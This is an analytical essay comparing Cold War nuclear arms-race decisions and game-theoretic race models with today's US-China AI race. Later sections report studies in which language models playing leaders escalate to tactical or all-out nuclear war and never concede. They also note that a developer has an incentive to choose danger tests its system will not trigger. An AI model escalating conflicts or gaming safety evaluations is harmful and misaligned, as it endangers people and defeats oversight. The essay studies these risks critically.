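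Industry had a clearer influence in the Soviet Union than in the United States, although President Eisenhower warned about a "military-industrial complex" in 1961. A critic in The New York Review of Books complained that McNamara's book about his time at the Pentagon never used the term. American companies lobbied for contracts, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the military services and members of Congress who wanted the same weapons.

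The best evidence for the *domestic politics* explanation comes from McNamara's decisions. The journalist David Halberstam, in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), reports that White House advisers told Kennedy that 450 missiles would be as effective as the 950 McNamara wanted. McNamara agreed, and when Kennedy asked why he still wanted 950, McNamara said it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered. The story is second-hand, but it fits Ball's account of the Minuteman force as a political compromise.

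The limited missile defence was a similar compromise. According to *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, Congress supported Nike-X and a new bomber over McNamara's objections. The State Department's Office of the Historian reports that McNamara told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full defence.

New *technology* gave officials more options, which they could still refuse, although it can also seem to have driven the race. In the 1967 speech, McNamara described a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons, in which a system that works creates pressure to deploy it. MIRVs fit this description well. But the United States cancelled a nuclear-powered aircraft after ten years of work and the XB-70 bomber after nine.

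Leaders also cared about status. The National Security Archive (2021) notes that neither superpower wanted to be "inferior". After the 1972 agreements left the Soviets with more missile launchers, the Senate insisted that any future treaty give the United States equal numbers, although the country still had about three times as many strategic warheads as the Soviets. Status helps explain why politicians cared so much about numbers that were easy to compare. As a motive, however, it is hard to distinguish from fear, because a frightened government and a proud one may both try to match a rival.

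### The claim that the United States never led

*The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, by Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), rejects the idea that American programmes drove the race. Its publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, is a think tank that supports modernising American nuclear forces and building missile defences. The study is partly a response to opponents of these programmes. It relies on interviews with former officials, some of whom had been responsible for nuclear weapons or missile defence policy.

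It accepts that the two countries influenced each other but finds no evidence that the Soviets reciprocated American restraint. Several of the officials cited what Harold Brown, by then Carter's defence secretary, told Congress in 1979: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The remark fits Hines's conclusion that the Soviet Union would probably have kept building anyway, but it would also fit a country that was still trying to catch up.

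The study's main weakness is that it starts in the late 1960s. By then the United States had built its 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so the study leaves out the years in which an American buildup was most likely to have caused a Soviet one. There is also at least one good example of one side matching the other's restraint. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Gorbachev had other reasons, since the Soviet Union was falling apart and he feared losing control of its weapons.

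In another paper, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) goes further and says that the United States does not appear to have been the lead cause of any action-reaction arms race. MIRVs are a difficult case for this claim because the United States deployed them first, partly in response to a Soviet missile defence it had overestimated, and the Soviets then copied them.

Trachtenberg and colleagues also quote a Pentagon history of the competition from 1945 to 1972, which found "complex patterns of mutual influence". The history rejected both sweeping claims about action-reaction cycles and claims about an inexorable Soviet plan. This account is more convincing than either McNamara's law or the institute's denial because it fits both the American decision not to match Soviet ICBMs and the Soviet decision to copy MIRVs.

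### Did the strategists matter?

The historian Bruce Kuklick argues in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that civilian strategists had little effect on what governments did. In his view, politicians made decisions for their own reasons, and the strategists mostly gave them respectable ways to explain those decisions. McNamara gave shifting reasons for an almost fixed number of missiles, which supports Kuklick's argument.

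RAND's study of bomber bases changed the Air Force's plan, so analysis sometimes did more than justify decisions already made. Justifications can also have effects, as when assured destruction helped McNamara refuse the Air Force more missiles.

Kuklick's argument explains decisions about how many weapons to buy better than decisions about how to protect them. An Air Force general could accept safer bases without giving up any bombers, and a Soviet official could strengthen silos without closing a factory. But an analyst who recommended fewer weapons was asking someone to lose money, jobs or influence.

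The table applies the timing test to the main decisions. The ratings are judgments, and the Soviet ones rely heavily on participants' memories.

| Decision | Did analysis come first? | What it did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bombers switch to overseas refuelling stops, 1953–54 | Yes | Changed the outcome | Fairly strong |
| Kennedy enlarges the missile programme, March 1961 | Yes, including estimates that were far too high | May have raised the number | Weak |
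| US plans 1,200 Minutemen, 1961–63 | No, the rough total came first | Supplied reasons afterwards | Fairly strong |
| US stops at 1,000 Minutemen, mid-1960s | Yes | Helped to hold the limit | Moderate |
| US rejects a full defence against Soviet missiles, 1964–67 | Yes | Helped to change the outcome | Moderate |
| US announces a defence against China, 1967 | Yes, but most of it argued against a large defence | Supplied a reason for a political compromise | Fairly strong |
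| US develops and deploys MIRVs, from 1964 | Partly, since the greater-than-expected threat came later | Supplied a reason and set a date for Poseidon | Fairly strong |
| US approves Safeguard, 1969 | Yes | Gave both sides arguments, with no clear effect on the vote | Moderate |
| Both sides sign the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Probably contributed | Weak to moderate |
| US military buildup, from 1979 | Yes, including Team B | Supplied reasons, with an unclear effect on its size | Weak |
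| Soviets strengthen their silos, after 1966 | Yes | Changed the outcome | Moderate |
| Soviets choose between two ICBMs, 1969 | Yes | Leaders accepted the argument but built both | Moderate |
| Soviets modernise nuclear weapons for Europe, early 1970s | Yes | Leaders rejected the findings | Moderate |
| Soviets decline to match all of SDI, 1980s | Yes | Probably helped to restrain spending | Moderate |

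## In theory, does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

Officials made most of these decisions while guessing at the other side's forces or plans. Better information makes a race safer in some formal models, but in others, two rivals who learn that they are nearly level take bigger risks to win. Most of the models describe races to build a new technology, such as advanced AI, in which skimping on safety can cause a disaster for everyone. They fit the missile race imperfectly, because its main danger came from using the weapons rather than building them.

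### When rivals learn that they are close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, which is how well it could do if it took no precautions. This is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of *safety* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

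*Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if the winner causes a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely. When enmity is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and µ is 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent, but a tenth of those wins would end in disaster, so its chance of a safe win would fall to 49 percent.

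If each team knows only its own capability, its best policy is to set its safety level at half its capability. A more capable team is more likely to be ahead already, so it has less reason to reduce safety.

If both capabilities are public, the leader has to worry about what the other team could do. Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.4. B could drop all its precautions and score 1.4, so A can't raise its safety level above 0.1 without risking a loss. If B's capability is 0.3, A can take every precaution and still win.

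| What the teams know | Risk of disaster if A has 1.5 and B has 1.4 | Risk if A has 1.5 and B has 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% |
| Both capabilities | 90% | 0% |

Public knowledge is therefore dangerous in a close race and helpful in a lopsided one. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the average risk for two teams over all possible capabilities:

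| Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues emphasise that ignorance is always safest. But a government cannot forget what its own laboratories can do, so it is more useful to compare the last two columns. They show that public knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and cutting corners gains a team a lot.

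Lower enmity also reduces the risk directly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. When enmity is 1, µ is 2 and both capabilities are public, the average risk falls from 42 to 25 percent if the winner gives away half its profits and firms value that money 80 percent as much as money they keep. Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to leave such a pledge after learning who was ahead.

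In September 1961, the United States discovered that the Soviets had very few ICBMs, a situation that resembles the model's lopsided case. Learning that it was far ahead should have made the United States feel able to take more precautions, but the Air Force kept flying armed bombers around the clock until 1968 because it feared a surprise attack. The model does not include surprise attacks, since a side can lose only by finishing second.

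### When the better team can lose

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one state's score is higher than its rival's by *d*, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−*md*))

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, and a 99 percent chance if *m* is 10. Decisiveness is low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when they are improving a technology they already understand.

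More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small gain in speed is worth more. When knowledge is public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back on safety. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the earlier model is the extreme case in which decisiveness, *m*, is infinite.

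Their examples come from secret programmes. During the Second World War, American physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Edward Teller also feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he would have done nothing for the bomb.

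The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best Cold War match for the theory. It was secret, and an anthrax leak from one of its laboratories killed people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet biologists said fear of the United States catching up had encouraged them to put performance ahead of safety. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so accurate information would have removed much of their reason to hurry, if they had believed it.

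*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar formula to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost everything. Each of two states either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A catastrophe does harm *C* to both states, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. The paper's uncertainty measure, σ, is the inverse of decisiveness.

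For two equally capable states that each gain nothing if the other wins, their formulas give these results:

| Uncertainty (σ) | Only racing is stable | Racing and pausing are both stable | Only pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | *C* below 0.8 | *C* from 0.8 to 2.2 | *C* above 2.2 |

If *C* is 1, two states can agree to pause under the higher uncertainty but not under the lower, because a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68 percent when σ is 0.2. In the middle column the states are playing an assurance game. The informal halt to nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 worked in a similar way.

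Roussel and colleagues conclude that being certain superintelligence is possible encourages states to race. Their formulas do not quite support this, because one of the two states always wins, so they don't cover a race that may have no prize. They do show that a race is less intense when effort is a poor guide to who will win. A real chance that nobody can build superintelligence might still discourage racing, but a government could also decide that it must find out before its rival does. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

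### Does falling behind make people reckless?

A team that learns it is far behind may give up or take bigger risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard waits until it has caught up to use a risky technology if the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

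Khrushchev's decision in 1962 to put missiles in Cuba fits the hostile case. The Americans had by then discovered how few ICBMs he had, and medium-range missiles in Cuba were a quick way to threaten American cities. He also wanted to protect Cuba from an invasion, so weakness was probably only part of his reason.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the idea on volunteers. Two players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Every unsafe choice raised the risk that a player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

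The experimenters found no significant difference in how safely players behaved when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent, though they had predicted that players would behave more safely at the higher risk. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The experimenters then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people from 172 pairs.

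The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. For a player who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development, seeing the opponent choose it in the previous round raised that chance to about 65 percent.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, being one step ahead lowered a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to about 43 percent. This result was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Being ahead also seemed to have the opposite effect on players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, making them slightly more likely to repeat it.

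The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so neither player could endanger the other. The experiment also did not compare players who could see their opponent's choices with players who could not. The copying suggests that learning of a rival's recklessness can make a player reckless too, but only such a comparison could show whether hiding that information would make a race safer.

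### Seeing a rival stop

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour slowing AI development if their competitors did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask what would stop firms with these preferences from slowing down. In their model, two firms advance a technology, and each step forward risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Either firm can stop for good and keep earning from what it has built, but the risk ends only when both stop.

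A firm that is level with its rival wants to keep developing as long as another month would raise its profits by a larger percentage than that month's chance of disaster. Beyond that point, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did. If each can immediately see what the other does, both stop there, because each knows its rival will see it stop and do the same.

This cooperation can break down if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2 percent a month. A firm that stops faces a 2 percent risk if its rival notices and stops after a month, but a 38 percent risk if that takes two years. The firm also falls further behind while it waits. If firms take long enough to notice, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

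Faster detection does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might never stop. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race endlessly. But each firm would like to stop second, and quick detection gives it less to lose by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped immediately, although a large enough improvement restores it.

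The Soviets could see that the United States had stopped at 1,000 Minutemen, and they kept building. The model can explain this only if they did not share the preference for both sides stopping. Hines's interviews suggest they did not, because they thought they needed superiority to be safe.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of that research. Firms can race at full speed or go only fast enough to stay level with safety research.

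Suppose developing at full speed adds 20 percent a year to a firm's profits, and its rival's development at full speed takes away 10 percent. Safety research advances at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. If getting ahead of safety research carries a risk of disaster below 5 percent a year, permanently keeping pace with it is not an equilibrium. Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria. Above 10 percent, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.

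The results change if firms can hide their progress until they release a product. A firm that secretly races for a year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. If the risk of disaster is 6 percent a year, the firms keep pacing only if progress stays hidden for less than about ten and a half months. At 9 percent, they keep pacing even if it stays hidden for about six years. Below 5 percent, no amount of monitoring makes them pace. This is a good argument for outside evaluators who can see unreleased AI systems, but only where the firms already fear a disaster enough to want a limit.

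MIRVs fit this model better than silos do, because satellites could count silos but not the warheads on the missiles inside. A country that held back on MIRVs could not easily prove it, and McNamara's planners assumed that the Soviets would have them as soon as the United States did.

### Inspection that shows where to aim

These firms can let outsiders in without harm, but a country with weapons to protect may not be able to. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also expose a country to attack. If a rival needs to see more than the country can safely show, they reach no deal, even though both would be better off with one.

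Early Soviet ICBMs fit this argument well. In mid-1961 the Soviets had four launchers. Inspectors who could prove there were no others would have learned where all four were, and a handful of American bombs could then have destroyed them. By 1972 the Soviets had about 1,500 ICBMs and 500 submarine missiles, so the United States could no longer disarm them by knowing where the silos were. American satellites had already found the silos, so the Soviets revealed little new by accepting satellite monitoring in a treaty.

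The argument also helps explain why the 1972 agreement capped fixed ICBM launchers and left out mobile ones. A missile on a truck is safe because the rival doesn't know where it is, so proving how many there are could reveal their locations and make them all vulnerable.

It is harder to say how often this problem was decisive. A government that wants superiority will refuse a limit however safe the monitoring is, and it can use fear of spies as an excuse. In the 1950s, Soviet objections to inspectors protected both a weak force and Khrushchev's bluff about its strength.

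### Who is ahead, how dangerous it is, and who is keeping a promise

A single tool can provide three kinds of information, and each can affect a race differently. The table uses two examples, the two-team race in which team A has a capability of 1.5 and the firms choosing between racing and pacing.

| Kind of information | What the rivals learn | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is ahead | The two teams are almost level | 25% risk of disaster | 90% |
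| Who is ahead | The two teams are far apart | 25% risk of disaster | 0% |
| How dangerous the technology is | The risk is 6 percent a year, not 4 | Permanent pacing is impossible | Pacing is possible |
| Whether a rival is keeping a promise | Hidden progress now comes to light after six months, not two years, at a 6 percent risk | Permanent pacing is impossible | Pacing is possible |
| Whether a rival is keeping a promise | Each of two almost level teams can prove that it is taking every precaution | 90% risk of disaster | 0% |

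The same inspection could lead to the situation in either the first or the last row. Inspectors who visit both teams learn how capable and how careful each one is. If they publish their findings and there is no agreement on safety, the teams race faster. If the teams have promised to take full precautions and neither can secretly break that promise, the inspection removes the danger.

The trailing team would also gain from this agreement, unless it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If enmity is 0.9, for example, team B gets 0.1 when A wins with full precautions and only about 0.01 when A has to hurry. The race would be safer still if inspectors reported only whether each team had kept its promise.

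Real rivals may also disagree about who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that current assessments are imprecise. Two countries could look at the same test results and each conclude that it is narrowly behind, though at most one could be right. Both would then have the laggard's reason to hurry.

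Information about danger can also speed up a race. Teller's colleagues calculated that a bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, which removed a reason to delay. The calculation was correct and useful, but relying on it would have been catastrophic if it had been wrong, and knowing more about Germany would not have corrected the error.

Who learns about the danger also matters. In the Fudenberg and Koh models, both firms know the risk. If only one firm discovers that the technology is more dangerous than it seemed, it may slow down while its rival continues, so it has good reason to share the evidence. But the rival may suspect a trick, particularly if the firm giving the warning is falling behind.

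The casualty briefings gave Eisenhower and Kennedy a much better reason to avoid war than to stop building missiles, because the danger of nuclear weapons came mainly from their use.

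## Which AI-era tools resemble the Cold War ones, and what do early results show?

The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) opens with remarks by President Trump, who says the United States is leading China in AI "by a lot", and his interior secretary, Doug Burgum, who says the country "cannot lose" the AI arms race. The Trump administration wants to move faster even though it thinks the United States is already winning, whereas American politicians in 1960 demanded more missiles because they thought the Soviets were pulling ahead.

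Estimates of the AI gap now serve much the same purpose as the old missile estimates. Researchers have also put language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in charge of fictional countries in nuclear crises. Other tools might help governments agree on a limit, if someone can find a way to check compliance.

### How far behind is China?

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that China's best models lag behind America's "by several months or more". David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, said on the podcast that the American lead was three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom you ask. In the race models, a three-month lead could mean a dangerously close race, while eighteen months could be fairly comfortable.

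One way to measure a lead in months is to give both countries' models the same test and find how long ago an American model first matched the best Chinese model's current score. The answer depends on both the gap in scores and how fast American scores have been rising. Suppose the best American model scores 80 and the best Chinese model scores 68. If American scores have been rising by 2 points a month, China is six months behind. If they have been rising by 4 points a month, it is three months behind.

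A test may also hide a real difference if it is so easy that both models score above 95. Companies can keep their best models to themselves, so a comparison of released models may overstate or understate the true gap.

Other comparisons give very different pictures. These figures come from Chan's testimony:

| What is compared | Result | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | The US leads by several months or more | Depends on the test and on which models are public |
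| Spending | Four US companies plan $650 billion for 2026, and Alibaba plans over $53 billion in three years | Chinese developers have learned to do more with fewer chips |
| AI chips | Chinese chips had 41% of China's market in 2025 | Market share does not measure quality, and the best Chinese chips are well behind Nvidia's |
| Downloads | Chinese models lead on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | Most of the best American models cannot be downloaded |

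The average American company in the table plans to invest roughly nine times as much a year as Alibaba, but China is ahead in downloads.

Chan also thinks the two countries want different things from AI. Many American developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any mental work a person can. Chinese policymakers are more interested in putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. If he is right, Americans who assume that Beijing is racing towards general intelligence are projecting their own goals onto a rival, as analysts did during the bomber gap scare.

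His evidence is mostly China's published plans and its industry's behavior. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, do talk about general intelligence. The government may also have limited its goals because it is short of chips, and those goals could change if it had more chips.

The AI gap is in one way easier to study than the missile gap was, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models and American researchers can test them directly. Nobody in Washington could examine a Soviet ICBM in 1960. But analysts eventually learned how many launchers the Soviets had, while there may never be an equivalent figure for how many months China was behind the United States in 2026, because the answer depends on what is measured.

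### A lead as a reason to hurry

The same estimate can support opposite policies. People who want to sell more chips to China can cite a short lag as proof that export controls have failed, while people who want stricter controls can cite it as proof that chips are getting past the existing ones.

Ryan Hass, the podcast's host, says the Trump administration often cites the race to explain its push to produce more energy and limit regulation of AI companies. Edelman thinks the race is mostly "a rationalization of policy" in the United States, though he believes it plays a more genuine role in China. He served under a Democratic president and may be inclined to doubt a Republican one. Still, his view fits the way the race can justify the same policies whether the US lead is small and at risk or large and too valuable to lose. If no estimate of the lead would change those policies, the estimates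 are probably not the reason for them.

A government could also sensibly want the biggest lead it can get. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the competition is real because the United States and China have incompatible political goals. Their examples include Chinese planning for an invasion of Taiwan. The think tank that published the paper, the National Institute for Public Policy, also denied that American programmes drove the nuclear arms race.

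They are right that a better estimate of the gap would not end the rivalry. The Soviet Union, too, was a real rival even when its missile force was tiny. But a rival's existence does not show how far ahead it is, or that going "as quickly as possible", as they recommend, is the safest response.

Much of the public evidence about AI comes from the companies that build it. According to Chan, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large campaigns to copy their models' abilities by training cheaper models on the originals' answers. Anthropic attributes several of these campaigns to Chinese developers. Dodge and Hochberg rely on Anthropic for two more examples. The company said that one of its unreleased models had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its technology against about 30 targets and succeeded in about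 four cases.

These companies know their own systems better than anyone else. But they gain if the government restricts their Chinese competitors and customers think their models are powerful. The Air Force was in a similar position when it estimated Soviet missile strength. Its reports could be honest and still need checking by someone with less to gain.

American chip controls may also be causing some of the competition they were meant to help the United States win. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market. Chan says the controls have slowed Chinese developers in the near term but pushed Beijing into a far bigger effort to make its own chips. This looks like the action-reaction model, though China had already set out in 2014 to lead the world in chips by 2030, so some of the increase would have happened anyway.

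### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither was shown the other's choices before making its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also included accidents, in which the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one. The other model saw the action but was not told it was an accident.

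The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones are aimed at the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

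The percentages fit 14 appearances per model, if both sides of a model's game against itself count. Gemini's 7 percent is therefore one all-out war, and GPT-5.2's 14 percent is two. Both of GPT-5.2's were accidents in which it chose a serious escalation and the program raised it to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Some of Payne's footnotes describe such a move as GPT-5.2's own choice, contradicting his main text.

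No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it lost every game without a deadline but won 75 percent of those with one. In two of the games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

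These models used nuclear weapons far more often than the American officials in Pauly's study, who used them in only two of 26 games. But the games were very different. Payne's models had to choose from a list with many nuclear options, every game ended with a winner, and the instructions described one of the two leaders as inclined to take risks.

Payne was impressed that the models reasoned about the advantages of seeming unpredictable and about escalation as a ladder, an idea from the RAND nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. However, the models' instructions mentioned "escalation control" and described one leader as unpredictable. The models had probably also learned from decades of writing about Kahn and Schelling. The games may therefore be better evidence of how well a model can imitate a Cold War strategist than of what it would recommend to a real president.

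Games played by models also lack the main benefit of the Cold War games. The officials who played in Schelling's games learned what it felt like to make decisions in a crisis and could remember it in a real one. When models play both sides, officials can only read the transcript. But researchers can repeat the game as often as they like, which nobody could do with senior officials.

### The same question, five times

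*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable the models' answers were by repeating questions. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about crisis escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

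In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers.

GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games, partly because the games lasted about 16 turns on average and one nuclear attack was enough to count. A model with a 1.9 percent chance of attacking each turn would do so in about 26 percent of 16-turn games. The rest presumably came from the design of the games, in which an opponent kept escalating and time was sometimes running out.

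The models also often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Even a fairly consistent model can produce this result, because one that gives its usual answer 85 percent of the time will give it five times in a row only 44 percent of the time. But an adviser who asks once can't tell whether the reply is the usual one.

The answers also changed with the country being advised and the wording of the question. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the question said that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Jensen and colleagues also summarise *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned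 in Japanese than in English.

Some of this sensitivity may be reasonable, since a human expert might also give different advice to North Korea and France. Jensen and colleagues say they cannot judge from their study which differences are justified. A recommendation that changes with the language of the question is harder to defend.

Tests from 2024 had already found that models tended to escalate in simulated conflicts and could be more aggressive than human experts. Neither those tests nor the newer ones involved a real decision. Jensen and colleagues say their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce how anyone uses these models, and newer models have since replaced most of the ones they and Payne tested. The studies are good evidence that an official should not rely on a single answer, but we can't infer much from them about whether AI advice would make a real government more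 aggressive.

### Can anyone check an AI agreement?

Satellites made the 1972 missile agreements possible because a silo is large, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything else. Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI has none of these qualities. The same model can write a legal brief or help with a cyberattack, and an inspector would see no difference. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American companies obey the law. They also think China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind.

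The Soviet biological weapons programme supports their argument better than the missile treaties do. Moscow signed a ban without inspections in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme in laboratories that were hard to tell apart from civilian ones.

Some supporters of arms control also admit that verification is a serious problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model used by a military will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. As its title indicates, it concludes that researchers should help solve the problem, which is the opposite of Dodge and Hochberg's conclusion.

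But Dodge and Hochberg weaken their case by saying that computing power cannot be inspected or capped while also wanting the United States to deny China advanced chips, including chips already in circulation and those it can rent through the cloud. Officials who could track chips well enough to do that could also help count them for an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that a treaty requires China's cooperation, while the United States can refuse to sell chips on its own. This is true, but their own examples of smuggling and rented chips show how poorly the current controls keep China from using advanced chips.

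According to a note at the end of their paper, Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section with the main argument about verification, using ideas from a conversation with one of the authors. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but readers should judge it on its evidence rather than treat it as an expert's independent conclusion, especially since a model may answer differently when asked again.

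Large data centres are probably the closest thing AI has to missile silos. Edelman says people now measure them by the electricity they use, and Chan reports that American ones are reaching a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Such a building would be hard to hide from a satellite, but a photograph could not show what its computers were doing, just as it could not show how many warheads were in a silo.

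More efficient methods could also get around a limit on chips, as MIRVs got around the 1972 limit on launchers. Suppose two countries freeze the number of chips they have, but every year their researchers halve the computing power needed for a given result. After three years, the same chips can do eight times as much. Chinese developers have already had to focus on such improvements because export controls left them with fewer chips.

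AI may help check older kinds of agreement. Allison and Herzog (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the organisation that monitors nuclear testing already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. However, they worry that AI will also make secret weapons programmes easier to hide, and that concealment will improve faster than detection. Commercial companies keep improving the tools a cheat could use, while detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis, as it did after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991.

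Their model scores detection at 50 today and concealment at 20. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, so the model cannot predict when concealment will catch up. It is more useful for showing why timing matters, because a government that waits for a disaster before paying for better inspection may have no good way to detect cheating in the meantime.

### What would a danger threshold measure?

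McNamara's assured destruction test gave him a number at which he could stop buying missiles. An AI company or government could adopt a similar rule to stop developing or releasing a system once tests showed it had a dangerous ability.

AI developers would have different incentives from McNamara's. A force that passed his test was good enough, so he could stop adding to it without giving up anything he had paid for. If an AI system crosses a danger threshold, its developer cannot sell something it has already spent heavily on, so it has a reason to prefer a test that the system will not trigger. This is a good argument for letting outsiders choose and run the tests.

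The results also depend on which behaviour the tests measure. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini was the most likely of the eight models to choose no escalation, which it did 58 percent of the time, but it was also the most likely to choose nuclear use. A rule based on the first measure would rank it as the safest model, and one based on the second would rank it as the most dangerous.

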